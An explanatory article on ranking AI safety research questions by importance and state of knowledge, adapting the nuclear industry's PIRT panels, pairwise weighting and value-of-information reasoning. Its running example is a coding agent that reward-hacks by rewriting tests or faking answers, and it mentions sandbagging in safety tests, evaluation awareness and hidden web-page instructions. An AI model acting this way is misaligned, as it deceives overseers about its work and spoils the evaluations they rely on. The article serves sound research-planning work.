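# Prioritising AI safety research questions by importance and state of knowledge

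## What does it mean to rank research questions by importance and state of knowledge?

Prioritising AI safety research means deciding which questions about harmful AI behaviour should get limited money and working time. There are many candidates. For example, an AI system might cause harm because its designers gave it a poor objective, because it underperforms on purpose in safety tests, or because an attacker hid instructions in a web page that it reads. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a synthesis of 74 earlier frameworks that together document 1,725 risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical areas of research on AI reliability and security. They name three obstacles to this work: too little money, too few researchers with the right skills, and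 uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most for a given effort.

Experts disagree about the ranking. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues fear that without better guidance, funders will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing style of research.

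Nuclear engineers have long had a similar problem, because many physical processes might matter in a reactor accident and budgets cover the study of only some. They have experts score each process on both how much it matters and how well people understand it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this procedure, called PIRT for short, to guide research and develop rules, according to its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*.

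### The basic terms

A *mechanism* is a process that could affect whether a system causes harm. Nuclear engineers call this a "phenomenon". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger and a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail. Unlike either of these, a mechanism can also improve safety, as when flowing water carries heat away from reactor fuel.

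A *scenario* is the situation under study, defined by the system, what it is doing, the conditions and the duration. The *figure of merit* is the measurable outcome people have agreed to care about in that scenario. *Importance* is how much a mechanism changes the figure of merit in that scenario. *State of knowledge*, or knowledge level, is how well one can predict that effect from present evidence.

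Inspecting a steel pipe for cracks is a simple example. An inspector holds a probe against the outside of the pipe and sends ultrasound into the wall. A crack on the inner surface reflects some of the sound, and the echo shows where the crack is. More than twenty Japanese experts from industry and research institutions worked through this case in *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014). Their scenario specified the kinds of metal, the sizes of the parts and which side the crack was on. They chose two figures of merit: how reliably an inspection detects a crack, and how accurately it measures the crack's depth and length. The mechanisms were physical, such as how sound enters the metal, travels through it and reflects off the crack. Reflection has high importance if differences between crack surfaces greatly change the measured depth. The state of knowledge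 about it is good if an engineer who knows a crack's shape can predict the echo.

The panel left out the inspector's skill and the quality of the equipment because it wanted research topics in physics. Either might affect accuracy more than anything on the list, so a mechanism's absence from a ranking doesn't mean it is unimportant.

An example from AI is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what its designers wanted. If a company trains a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision) by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests, the agent may learn to rewrite the tests or to return the expected answers without computing them. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the general hazard as proxy misspecification, in which a strong system over-optimises a faulty objective.

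Suppose an agent repairs software overnight, and nobody reads its changes before they go live. The figure of merit is the share of repairs that pass the tests but leave the fault in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this share is 6%. If it would be 1% if the agent never gamed a test, reward hacking accounts for five of the six points and its importance is high. If it would still be 5%, nearly all the bad repairs are ordinary mistakes and the importance of reward hacking is low. The state of knowledge depends on whether engineers could have predicted the share before deployment. An engineer who has read a hundred transcripts of gamed tests may still have no idea how often the agent will game them in a new body of code, so the state of knowledge can be poor even for a well-known mechanism.

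### Four combinations

With two grades on each scale there are four possible results, and each suggests a different response.

| | Poor knowledge | Good knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Research | Engineering |
| **Low importance** | Monitoring | Leaving alone |

The case for research is strongest at the top left, because a better prediction there would bear on an outcome that people care about. At the top right, another study adds little, and the remaining work is to build known safeguards and get people to use them. Child safety comes close to this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the science there as "comparatively mature" and identifies the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. The fit is imperfect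 because, although filtering abuse material out of training data is largely a matter of adoption, making a safeguard survive later modification of an openly released model is still a research problem. A topic as broad as child safety can fall into two cells, which is a reason to score narrower mechanisms.

The bottom-left cell is awkward because a low score for importance is partly a guess when nobody can predict what a mechanism does. Sometimes a hard limit justifies the low score. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot read a malicious web page, however little anyone knows about how it would behave on one. Where no such limit exists, it makes sense to monitor the mechanism with little effort and score it again if new evidence suggests it matters.

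In practice, panels use finer grades. The Japanese experts used three grades each for importance and knowledge, and sorted the results into six priority levels. Topics with high importance and low knowledge came first. Those with high importance and intermediate knowledge shared second place with those with intermediate importance and low knowledge. Topics with low importance and low knowledge came fourth, and anything well understood came last, however important. The panel also moved a topic down one level when it wasn't highly confident in its scores.

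Some of this probably does not suit AI. *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* concedes that some people would put every poorly understood topic first, but defends its order by arguing that inspection accuracy affects safety less directly than accident-analysis software does. That argument is weaker when the feared outcome is a catastrophe. The rule about confidence seems even odder, because if experts are unsure whether a mechanism matters, and it might matter a great deal, finding out is itself a research question.

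How much effort a question deserves depends on its *tractability* as well as its place in the table. Tractability is the progress that a given amount of money or work would bring. Effort should also depend on the *value of information*, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision.

### Ignorance and chance

Knowing little about a question is a reason to research it only if research can improve that knowledge. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and research can reduce it. Chance variation remains even when people know the odds exactly, as with rolls of a fair die.

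Most real cases contain both epistemic uncertainty and chance. Suppose engineers give the coding agent 100 independent repair jobs and it games the tests in 4. They estimate a rate of 4%, with a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100), or about 2 percentage points. If they find the same share in 10,000 jobs, the standard error drops to about 0.2 points. The epistemic uncertainty about the rate has shrunk tenfold, but the agent still has a 4% chance of gaming the tests on the next job, however many trials they run. To guard against chance, they need a margin or a second line of defence, such as a programmer who checks the repair.

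The boundary between chance and ignorance can move. If someone discovers that the agent games tests mainly when the fault report is vague, some of what looked like chance was ignorance. Extra trials also can't reduce some kinds of ignorance. Casper and Mindermann report that some models have begun to show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they recognise that they are being tested, and that this reduces trust in some assessments. If the agent behaves differently once it recognises a test, 10,000 trials would measure its behaviour under test very precisely but may give a poor estimate of its behaviour at work. A researcher would need a different experiment to measure that.

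A single probability does not show the state of knowledge behind it. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers at 16.6% over five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards, which is almost the same as the chance of rolling a six (16.7%). Research on the die would be pointless, but new evidence could change the panel's figure a lot because, as the researchers note, it summarises belief and is not a calibrated frequency.

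### Risks, questions and interventions

Ranking risks, ranking research questions and ranking interventions are different tasks, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A ranking of risks orders bad outcomes or sources of harm by how likely and how severe they are. A ranking of research questions orders things people might find out, and a ranking of interventions orders things they might do. Recent surveys include an example of each, and the top items differ.

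Saeri and colleagues ranked 24 risks using a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in rounds in which participants see anonymised answers and may revise their own. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5% over five years without new safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas. The study of how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, though only three experts rated its importance. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, ranked interventions by asking 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four areas of risk. The top measure was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91% of experts, depending on the area, agreed would work.

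To turn a ranking of risks into a ranking of research questions, one must show that lack of knowledge is what prevents each risk from being reduced. Competition between developers tied for the highest average severity in the Delphi study, yet the experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%. This suggests they believed existing measures could remove much of the risk, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the large drop may partly reflect a high starting point, so the figures do not prove it. Still, a funder who read only the ranking of risks might pay for studies of a problem that mostly needs agreements and enforcement.

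A single research question can also bear on several risks, so its value is spread over several entries in a list of risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means automatically spotting unusual behaviour in a system. Research on it could help to catch gamed objectives, misuse for weapons research and unexpected new abilities.

Interventions should be considered separately because many of them require no discovery. In a survey by Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, assuming that the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it. Incident reporting can therefore be the top policy priority but a low priority for research funding. Experts may also doubt an intervention because nobody yet understands the mechanism it targets, in which case its low rank is a reason to research that mechanism.

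The lists also define "importance" differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. An expert could agree that a mechanism does great damage but still rate the area low because they doubt the solutions. None of the three surveys had experts score the state of knowledge on its own scale.

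### Importance in a stated scenario

A mechanism's importance can change greatly from one phase of a reactor accident to the next. *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, by Hanson, Wilson and colleagues (1989), analysed a break that severs a main coolant pipe of an American production reactor. It split the accident into phases and scored each mechanism from 1 to 9 in each phase. In roughly the first two seconds, the flow of coolant to the fuel falls while the reactor has yet to shut down. The figure of merit for this phase was the onset of significant voids (pockets of vapour in the coolant), and the rate at which water escapes through the break scored 7, which counts as high. In the later phase, when emergency pumps push in fresh water, the figure of merit was the drying out of the fuel surface. The escape rate scored 3 in this phase, which counts as low, while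 the score for pump performance rose from 5 to 7.

Both the phase and the figure of merit changed between the two scores, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. But an engineer asked to rate the flow through the break for "the accident", with nothing else specified, could have defended either a 3 or a 7.

Hanson and colleagues considered four figures of merit for the first phase and had to compromise. The least restrictive was keeping the fuel in a shape that water can still cool, but they doubted that there would be enough experimental data. They settled on voids, for which data existed or soon would, and accepted that this might prove stricter than necessary. AI researchers face a similar trade-off. Many of them fear deaths or a lasting loss of control, but what they can measure now is the rate of unauthorised actions, and a mechanism that affects that rate may not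 be one that leads to those harms.

The importance of reward hacking changes in the same way. If a programmer reads every repair before it goes live and catches most of those that game the tests, few of them reach customers, and reward hacking has little importance for the share of faulty repairs. Without the programmer, its importance rises, even though the agent is the same. If the company trains its next model on the agent's repairs, the ones that game the tests may affect that model too, which a figure of merit covering only tonight's repairs would miss.

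The scenario also includes a time horizon. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an older Future of Life Institute interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives advice that depends on when AI of broadly human ability arrives. If it is five years away, researchers should perhaps keep to the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent. If it is thirty years away, they have time for more theory. Two experts who score the same theoretical question differently may therefore disagree only about when such AI will arrive.

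## How does the ranking method used in nuclear safety work?

The phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) grew out of a change in how American regulators judged reactors. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show that the fuel would stay within safe limits during an accident. Engineers can't test this by wrecking a full-sized plant, so they simulate the accident on a computer. The older practice was to make these simulations deliberately pessimistic. For example, engineers who didn't know how fast heat would leave the fuel could assume that it left slowly. If the simulated fuel still stayed within the limits, they didn't need to find the true rate.

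By the end of the 1980s, the NRC also accepted "best-estimate" simulations, which are meant to predict what would really happen, with an estimate of how far off the prediction might be. These are harder to defend than pessimistic simulations, which can be wrong about a phenomenon as long as the error is on the safe side. A best-estimate simulation has to represent every important phenomenon well, and if engineers overlook one, they will understate the uncertainty. According to *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems*, PIRT began as a systematic, documented way to justify these simulations when a plant applied for a licence. Engineers used the ranking to identify which phenomena the simulation had to get right.

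Size was also a difficulty, because engineers usually tested their programs against small experimental rigs and then argued that the programs would be right about a full-sized reactor too. To strengthen that argument, *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson, 1990), a paper from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, proposed first identifying the phenomena that matter most in a given accident. Reviewers could then check that the program handled the effects of size correctly for those phenomena, even without full-scale data.

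### From an accident to a table

*Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* describes a fifteen-step version of the standard process. Dimenna and Larson's analysis of a single accident illustrates most of these steps, although they did not number their work this way.

In the example accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the backup supply fails too. The reactor's hot coolant normally gives up its heat by boiling this water, which is kept separate from it. The reactor shuts down at once, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The operators cool it by "feed and bleed", opening a relief valve to let hot coolant escape while high-pressure pumps inject cold water.

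In steps 1 to 5, the panel defines the issue, the objective, the system and the scenario. Once every member understands these in the same way, the panel chooses the figure of merit. Dimenna and Larson's issue was whether a simulation program could handle this accident. Their objective was to find the phenomena that most influenced whether feed and bleed would keep the water level above the reactor core, so they used the water level as the figure of merit. They also specified details that might affect the scores, for instance that the main coolant pumps lose power when the reactor shuts down and that the operator locks the relief valve open the first time it opens.

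Step 6 is a review of the evidence from experiments and calculations. The NRC now does this before it convenes a panel, often by hiring a national laboratory to survey the literature.

In steps 7 to 10, the panel draws up its list of phenomena. It names the broad processes, such as loss of pressure, then divides the accident into periods and the plant into components. This produces a grid, and for each cell the panel writes down everything that could plausibly happen there. Dimenna and Larson used two periods. In the first, which lasts less than ten minutes, the relief valve opens after 240 seconds and the boiling side of the steam generators is dry by 250 seconds. In the second, which lasts several hours, the injected water slowly cools the system. The grid helps the panel avoid missing phenomena, but only within the boundaries it drew in the first five steps.

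In steps 11 to 13, the panel ranks the phenomena by importance and reviews the result. Dimenna and Larson scored each phenomenon from 1 to 9 and counted 7 or more as high. In the first period, decay heat and the heat already stored in the core scored 9. In the second period, the formation of steam pockets scored 9 throughout the coolant system, while the flow of injected water and the flow out through the relief valve each scored 7.

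Step 14 is a sensitivity study. Engineers make a phenomenon stronger or weaker in a simulation and see how much the figure of merit changes. If the water level barely changes when they vary a phenomenon with a score of 9, either the score or the simulation is wrong. The results can therefore contradict the experts' scores, and some variants of PIRT rely much more heavily on such calculations. But panels don't always use calculations to check their scores. The Japanese panel on crack inspection instead used this step to discuss its earlier answers again.

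The last step is to write everything down. A good record includes the definition of each phenomenon, its scores and the reason for each score, so that someone who disagrees ten years later can see which assumption to dispute.

### Comparing two things at a time

An expert who scores a phenomenon directly has to weigh it against all the others at once. In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), the expert compares only two things at a time. It is an optional part of PIRT, at steps 12 and 13.

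Dimenna and Larson explain the ranking method using the example of choosing a car. A buyer cares about price, comfort and the dealer's service, and compares them in pairs. Each number in the table is how many times more important the item on the left is than the item at the top.

| | Price | Comfort | Service | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |
| **Comfort** | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
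| **Service** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.15 |

The buyer makes only the three judgements above the diagonal. The entries below it are the reciprocals of those judgements, because if price is four times as important as comfort, comfort is a quarter as important as price.

AHP calculates the weights from the matrix. If the buyer were perfectly consistent, each entry would be the ratio of two weights, aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ, and multiplying the matrix by the column of weights would give the same weights times 3, the number of items. Real judgements are rarely that consistent, so AHP uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the column of weights w that satisfies Aw = λw for the largest possible λ. Multiplying the matrix by this column still only rescales the weights. For three items, a shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root and divide by the sum of the three cube roots. For price,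 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, and its cube root is 2.29. The other two rows give 0.79 and 0.55, so the weight of price is 2.29/3.63, or 0.63.

The value of λ shows how badly the buyer's answers conflict. This buyer considers price four times as important as comfort, and comfort twice as important as service. Price should therefore be eight times as important as service, but the buyer said three. This makes λ 3.11, whereas consistent answers would give 3. AHP compares this excess with that of a matrix of random answers to produce a score, where zero means perfect consistency. AHP does not require anyone to remove contradictions. Dimenna and Larson point out that sports results can conflict in the same way, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C still beats A.

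The buyer then compares three cars on each criterion in the same way. Car A gets weights of 0.58 for price, 0.15 for comfort and 0.21 for service. Its overall score is 0.63 × 0.58 + 0.22 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.21 = 0.43. Car B scores 0.29 and car C scores 0.28. For a reactor accident, engineers compare the components within each period, then the phenomena within each component, and multiply the weights down the hierarchy.

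AHP uses a scale to turn the buyer's verbal judgements into numbers. On a five-point scale, "weak importance of one element over another" becomes a 2 and "absolute importance" a 5. On the nine-point scale recommended by AHP's inventor, Thomas Saaty, they become 3 and 9. (Dimenna and Larson label the matrix above as nine-point, but their results match it only if its entries are five-point.) When Dimenna and Larson converted the same verbal judgements to the nine-point scale, car A's score rose from 0.43 to 0.53, and car C overtook car B, 0.24 to 0.23.

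Dimenna and Larson are not very worried by the swap. They argue that nobody should distinguish between two items whose final scores are so close, and that the effect should matter less in a large hierarchy. This seems right for their aim, which was to identify the top few phenomena. But the choice of scale would be a problem for a funder who wanted to divide a research budget in proportion to the weights, because it would change the top item's share. The method also inflates the scores of items at the bottom when groups contain different numbers of items. Dimenna and Larson accept this because they discard those items anyway.

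Comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Three items need 3 and thirty need 435, which is one reason to split the items into a hierarchy. The arithmetic adds no knowledge of reactors, and Dimenna and Larson warn that none of their methods is a "magic formula or crystal ball". They value AHP mainly because it makes people consider interactions they might have missed and leaves a record of the reason for each comparison.

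### Separating importance from ignorance

Early PIRTs scored only importance. With practice, panels noticed that experts tended to rate a phenomenon as highly important when they meant that nobody understood it. The NRC's 2002 *Burnup Credit PIRT Report* calls this an "observed defect" and describes scoring knowledge separately as a new step.

The exercise concerned casks for moving and storing spent nuclear fuel. Fuel that has been in a reactor for years is less able to sustain a chain reaction than fresh fuel, but for a long time the NRC approved casks on the assumption that the fuel inside was fresh. This pessimistic assumption was simple and safe, but it led to casks with more neutron-absorbing material or wider spacing than they needed. Taking account of the fuel's real condition, known as "burnup credit", would mean fewer shipments and so less risk of a transport accident. In 1999 the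 NRC began to allow limited credit, then set up a panel to work out what it would need to know to allow more.

The panel considered a cask holding 32 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. In the scenario, an accident breaks the cask's seals and it fills with water, for example from a river. Water slows neutrons down, which makes a chain reaction more likely. The figure of merit was the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. At 1 or above, the reaction sustains itself. The panel excluded fuel that the accident had bent or damaged. The NRC limited the exercise to one cask and one accident because earlier panels had struggled when they considered several at once.

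The panel had sixteen members, about ten of whom attended a typical session. A panel of six to eight can usually agree on a single score through discussion, but this one was too large, so its members voted. They could abstain on anything they didn't know well enough.

A phenomenon's importance was high if its typical variation changed the multiplication factor by more than 2.0%, medium if by between 0.5% and 2.0%, and low if by less than 0.5%. Another engineer can therefore check an importance score with a simulation, although the panel formally adopted these limits only near the end of its ranking. The knowledge scale also had numbers. "Known" meant 75 to 100% of full understanding, "partially known" 25 to 75%, and "unknown" less than 25%. Nobody can measure what share of full understanding they have, so these percentages add little to the labels.

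Some of the votes were as follows.

| Phenomenon | Importance: high / medium / low | Knowledge: known / partially known / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy elements (actinides) in the fuel | 11 / 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| Fission products in the fuel | 11 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 6 / 0 |
| Burnup along the length of the fuel | 8 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 / 0 |
| Neutron reaction data (cross sections) | 10 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
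| Cask materials | 10 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 |
| Neutron absorbers built into the fuel | 0 / 9 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 0 |

Actinides, such as uranium and plutonium, show why the second score is useful. Everyone who voted thought they were highly important but that their effect was already known, so they needed little further study. Fission products, the lighter elements left after atoms split, make the fuel roughly 15 to 20% less reactive. A narrow majority thought the experimental evidence for some of them was still too uncertain. Burnup along the length of the fuel matters because the ends of a fuel rod burn less than the middle, so a calculation that assumes the same average burnup throughout misses the most reactive parts.

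The NRC's summary lists fission products, burnup along the length and reaction data as highly important but relatively poorly known. It leaves out cask materials, which meet the same criteria. All ten voters rated cask materials highly important and only partially known, a clearer result than for any of the three topics in the summary. The detailed discussion does mention this result, and explains that existing experiments don't cover the whole range of materials in cask designs.

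Nobody on the panel voted "unknown" for any of the 32 phenomena, perhaps because the physics was that well understood, so the panel used only two of the three points on the knowledge scale. The panel was also less independent than a group of its size might seem, because staff from Oak Ridge National Laboratory led much of the discussion and supplied the briefing papers, one of which already contained a ranking of priorities.

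The NRC published the vote counts and gave no formula for combining them into a single number. Such a formula could have hidden disagreement among the panel members. In the second half of the exercise, they judged how useful different experiments would be for checking the simulations. When they considered whether data from working reactors could help with one effect of neutron-absorbing rods, four members voted high, five voted low and none voted medium. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the average is 1.9, which rounds to medium.

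This second half led the panel to call for more chemical analyses of spent fuel. The panel saw no great need for new measurements on working reactors, because plenty existed, but at least six of the eight voters saw a high need for better documentation of the existing ones. Cask designers often couldn't use data that reactor operators already had. Part of the apparent gap in knowledge was therefore a failure to share data, and fixing that costs much less than running an experiment. The NRC expected the results to help set its research priorities and revise its guidance on casks.

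### From checking simulations to choosing research

Fire researchers then split the question of knowledge further. *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant* (Olivier and Nowlen, 2008) describes a panel of seven fire scientists from several countries, which Sandia National Laboratories ran for the NRC. The panel worked through a series of specific fires, including one in a plant's main control room, for which the figure of merit was the time until the operators had to leave.

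The panel scored each phenomenon for its importance to that prediction and for the state of knowledge about it. It added a third score for how well existing fire simulations could predict the phenomenon. Scoring knowledge and simulation separately is useful because the remedies differ. If scientists understand how smoke fills a room but the software represents it crudely, the software needs more programming, whereas a gap in understanding calls for more fire experiments. The panel identified several areas where fire simulations might need improvement. *A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) exercise for nuclear power plant*, a conference paper by Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues on the same exercise, states that one purpose was to help identify and prioritise future research.

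The sole purpose of the 2014 Japanese study of crack inspection was to choose research. The researchers saw that scientists and engineers were picking their own topics, and that topics chosen in universities often had little to do with what inspectors needed, so their panel included members from both industry and research institutions.

The panel kept the framework of PIRT but left out several steps. A pipe wall is much simpler than a reactor, so the panel didn't need to name broad processes or divide the case into periods and components, and it skipped steps 7 to 9. It also skipped AHP because its members were willing to judge importance directly.

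The panel's scores for knowledge and for its own confidence are additions to the standard fifteen steps. An earlier project on a new reactor design had also scored knowledge, to decide which tests the designers needed for certification. The panel had to attach a research theme to each factor that affects an inspection, such as how a crack's features alter the sound passing through it, and it ranked the themes. It did this once for ultrasonic testing and once for eddy-current testing, in which a coil creates electric currents in the metal and a crack disturbs them.

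The researchers compared the panel's list of factors with one from a European network of inspection specialists. The lists mostly matched, except that the Japanese panel had deliberately left out the inspectors' skill and the equipment. This is decent evidence that the panel had not forgotten much. The evidence for the ranking is weaker. The researchers concluded that their method was effective because the panel completed it and produced an orderly list of themes. They did not test whether work on the top themes improved inspections more than work on the others would have, or whether a second panel would have chosen the same themes. They still suggest that the method would suit other areas of technology.

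### New fuels, 2019 to 2024

The most recent exercises deal with fuels that few or no commercial reactors have used at scale, so panels have less experience to draw on. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Exercise for Spent Tri-Structural Isotropic Particles* (Dabrow, Angelici Avincola and Dame, 2024) reports an industry-funded exercise on whether fuel made of coated particles could itself count as containment for its radioactive contents during transport and storage. The NRC has sponsored three exercises on new fuels and on running fuel for longer. Several of the designs are "accident tolerant", meaning they should survive longer without cooling.

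The first, in April 2019, covered a thin chromium coating on cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. *Degradation and Failure Phenomena of Accident Tolerant Fuel Concepts* (Geelhood and Luscher, 2019) lists eight panel members from universities, consulting and industry, including a plating company. Two worked for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which ran the exercise and wrote the report. The members reviewed a draft survey of how the coated tubes might fail, prepared presentations on it and met in person to judge how much each kind of failure mattered. According to the NRC, the exercise was "instrumental" in its interim guidance to staff on coated cladding. This is the clearest case here of a PIRT changing regulation, though the NRC is judging a process it paid for.

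The second exercise ran from September 2020 to April 2021 and dealt with severe accidents, in which the fuel melts. Its panel met online five times. NRC's *Phenomena Identification Ranking Tables for Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs* gives two figures of merit: the radioactive material that escapes into the containment building's atmosphere and the quantity of flammable gas, such as hydrogen. Members tried to reach consensus and agreed to record any dissent. They used a grade in between when three grades were too coarse or they couldn't agree on one.

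The panel also scored conventional fuel so that it could separate how important a phenomenon is in any accident from how much a new fuel changes it. A phenomenon can dominate every severe accident and still need no new research if the new fuel doesn't affect it.

The findings varied a lot between designs. Cladding made of an iron, chromium and aluminium alloy differed most from what engineers were used to. The panel expected it to react with steam more slowly at first, but it could react a good deal after melting, and little was known about how it breaks down at high temperatures. That uncertainty affects predictions of nearly everything that happens later in the accident. The chromium coating mattered less, since the tube beneath it is still the usual zirconium alloy. Adding a little chromium oxide to the fuel made almost no difference, though data on the chemistry of fission products were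 lacking. If a laboratory could study only one of these designs, the iron alloy would be the obvious choice.

The knowledge scale in this exercise mixes state of knowledge with tractability. Knowledge was high if experimental data or validated simulations "are either available or can be generated", so a phenomenon that nobody had studied, but that somebody could easily test, would count as well understood. That may be reasonable for a regulator who wants to know whether a problem will delay a licence. It is misleading for a funder, because a cheap, unanswered question is often the best one to fund, and this scale would put it at the bottom of the list. The burnup panel's scale did not mix the two, so "high" knowledge in this exercise can't be directly compared with "known" in the burnup panel's.

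When the NRC first convened the panel, it said that the table would help it improve MELCOR, the program it uses to simulate severe accidents. It also thought that companies could use the tables in their safety arguments and that the US Department of Energy could use them to set research priorities. Soon after the panel's work, in June 2021, *FFRD Impact on the Containment Source Term* (Salay, Corson and Campbell, 2021) drew on the panel's insights to evaluate how fuel that breaks into fragments would affect the release of radioactive material inside the containment building.

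The third exercise, which ran from October 2023 to March 2024, covered fuel fragmentation. Fuel that stays in a reactor for longer is more likely to crumble in an accident, and if the cladding bursts, the fragments can escape into the coolant. In *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal*, Palazov, Bolger and colleagues (2024) scored phenomena for importance, level of knowledge and the related uncertainty. The panellists first ranked the phenomena individually, and the organisers planned to combine the tables afterwards. Ranking individually first lets each panellist form a view before hearing from more senior or talkative colleagues.

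According to an NRC summary of a panel meeting in December 2023, knowledge of how fragments travel through the coolant system was low. The summary recommends more work to develop and validate realistic models. It also suggests that engineers might use bounding approaches, which assume the worst plausible case, to assess whether escaped fuel would stop the core from cooling. This pessimistic method is still sensible when a worst-case assumption is acceptable and the research would be slow, even though best-estimate simulation was supposed to replace it.

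## How can the two scores be turned into a division of effort?

The simplest rule is to turn the grades into numbers and multiply importance by ignorance, which is the state of knowledge scored in reverse. Questions that are important and poorly understood rank highest, and a funder works down the list until the money runs out. The rule ranks questions sensibly at the top and bottom of the list but is unreliable in the middle, where most of the hard choices are.

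### Multiplying grades

When questions are ranked by multiplying their grades for importance and ignorance, the order can depend on which numbers stand for the grades. Suppose a panel grades question A high on importance but low on ignorance, because researchers already understand it well, and question B medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, A scores 3 × 1 = 3 and B scores 2 × 2 = 4, so B comes first. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B still scores 4, so A comes first, even though the panel's grades are the same.

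The grades form an *ordinal* scale, which gives an order but no distances. The panel agreed that high is above medium and medium is above low, but not how far apart they are, and the product of the two scores depends on those distances.

Companies have long had the same problem with risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems, including arithmetic on ordinal scores, and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of how the oil industry uses these grids. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

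Of the 30 papers they examined, 25 gave the worst risks the highest numbers and five gave them the lowest. This choice can reverse a ranking. In the example above, B ranked first when high counted as 3 and low as 1. If high counts as 1 and low as 3, the smallest product comes first, so A (1 × 3 = 3) ranks ahead of B (2 × 2 = 4).

Thomas and his colleagues also found that small changes to the boundaries between categories could reorder the risks. Another problem is that the top category has no upper limit. If every loss above $20 million counts as "catastrophic", a loss of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's after the Macondo oil-well blowout, scores no higher than one just over $20 million. A survey about AI would have the same problem if its top grade started at 100 deaths, because 100 deaths and human extinction would get the same grade.

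If one question is graded at least as high as another on both importance and ignorance, and higher on one of them, it comes first however the panel numbers the grades. For other pairs, somebody has to decide whether a step in importance outweighs a step in ignorance. The Japanese panel on crack inspection made these decisions openly by writing down a ranking of the combinations of grades. This is better than multiplying the scores, which hides the decisions, but it still gives only an order. A funder dividing a budget also needs to know how much more one answer is worth than another.

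### What an answer is worth

One can value an answer by comparing what people would do with and without it. Suppose the company whose coding agent repairs software overnight is considering a study of whether the agent often games its tests. For simplicity, assume that reward hacking is either common in the company's software, with probability p, and will cause a loss of L if nobody prevents it, or is rare and harmless. The company can pay a programmer C to read every repair, which prevents the loss entirely.

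Without the study, the company can do nothing, which costs pL on average, or hire the programmer, which costs C whether or not the problem is real. If it cares only about average cost, it takes the cheaper option and pays min(pL, C) on average.

A perfect study would reveal the truth before the company decides. If reward hacking is common, the company pays the smaller of L and C. If it is rare, the company pays nothing. The average cost is therefore p·min(L, C). The value of perfect information is the difference between the two costs:

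V = min(pL, C) − p·min(L, C)

The table shows some examples where L is 100, which could be in thousands of dollars.

| Probability p | Safeguard cost C | Cost without the answer | Average cost with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The company would do nothing at p = 0.02 and hire the programmer at p = 0.9, and it would usually be right in both cases. The answer is worth most at p = 0.2, where the two choices have the same expected cost. If the safeguard cost 150, the company would never buy it, even if it were certain of losing 100, so the answer would be worth nothing at any value of p.

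As long as the safeguard costs less than the loss, the value of an answer rises as p(L − C) to a peak at p = C/L, which is 0.2 here, and then falls as (1 − p)C. Ignorance matters only where an answer could change a decision. The company knows least about whether reward hacking is common at p = 0.5, but the answer is worth only 10 there because the company would hire the programmer even without it.

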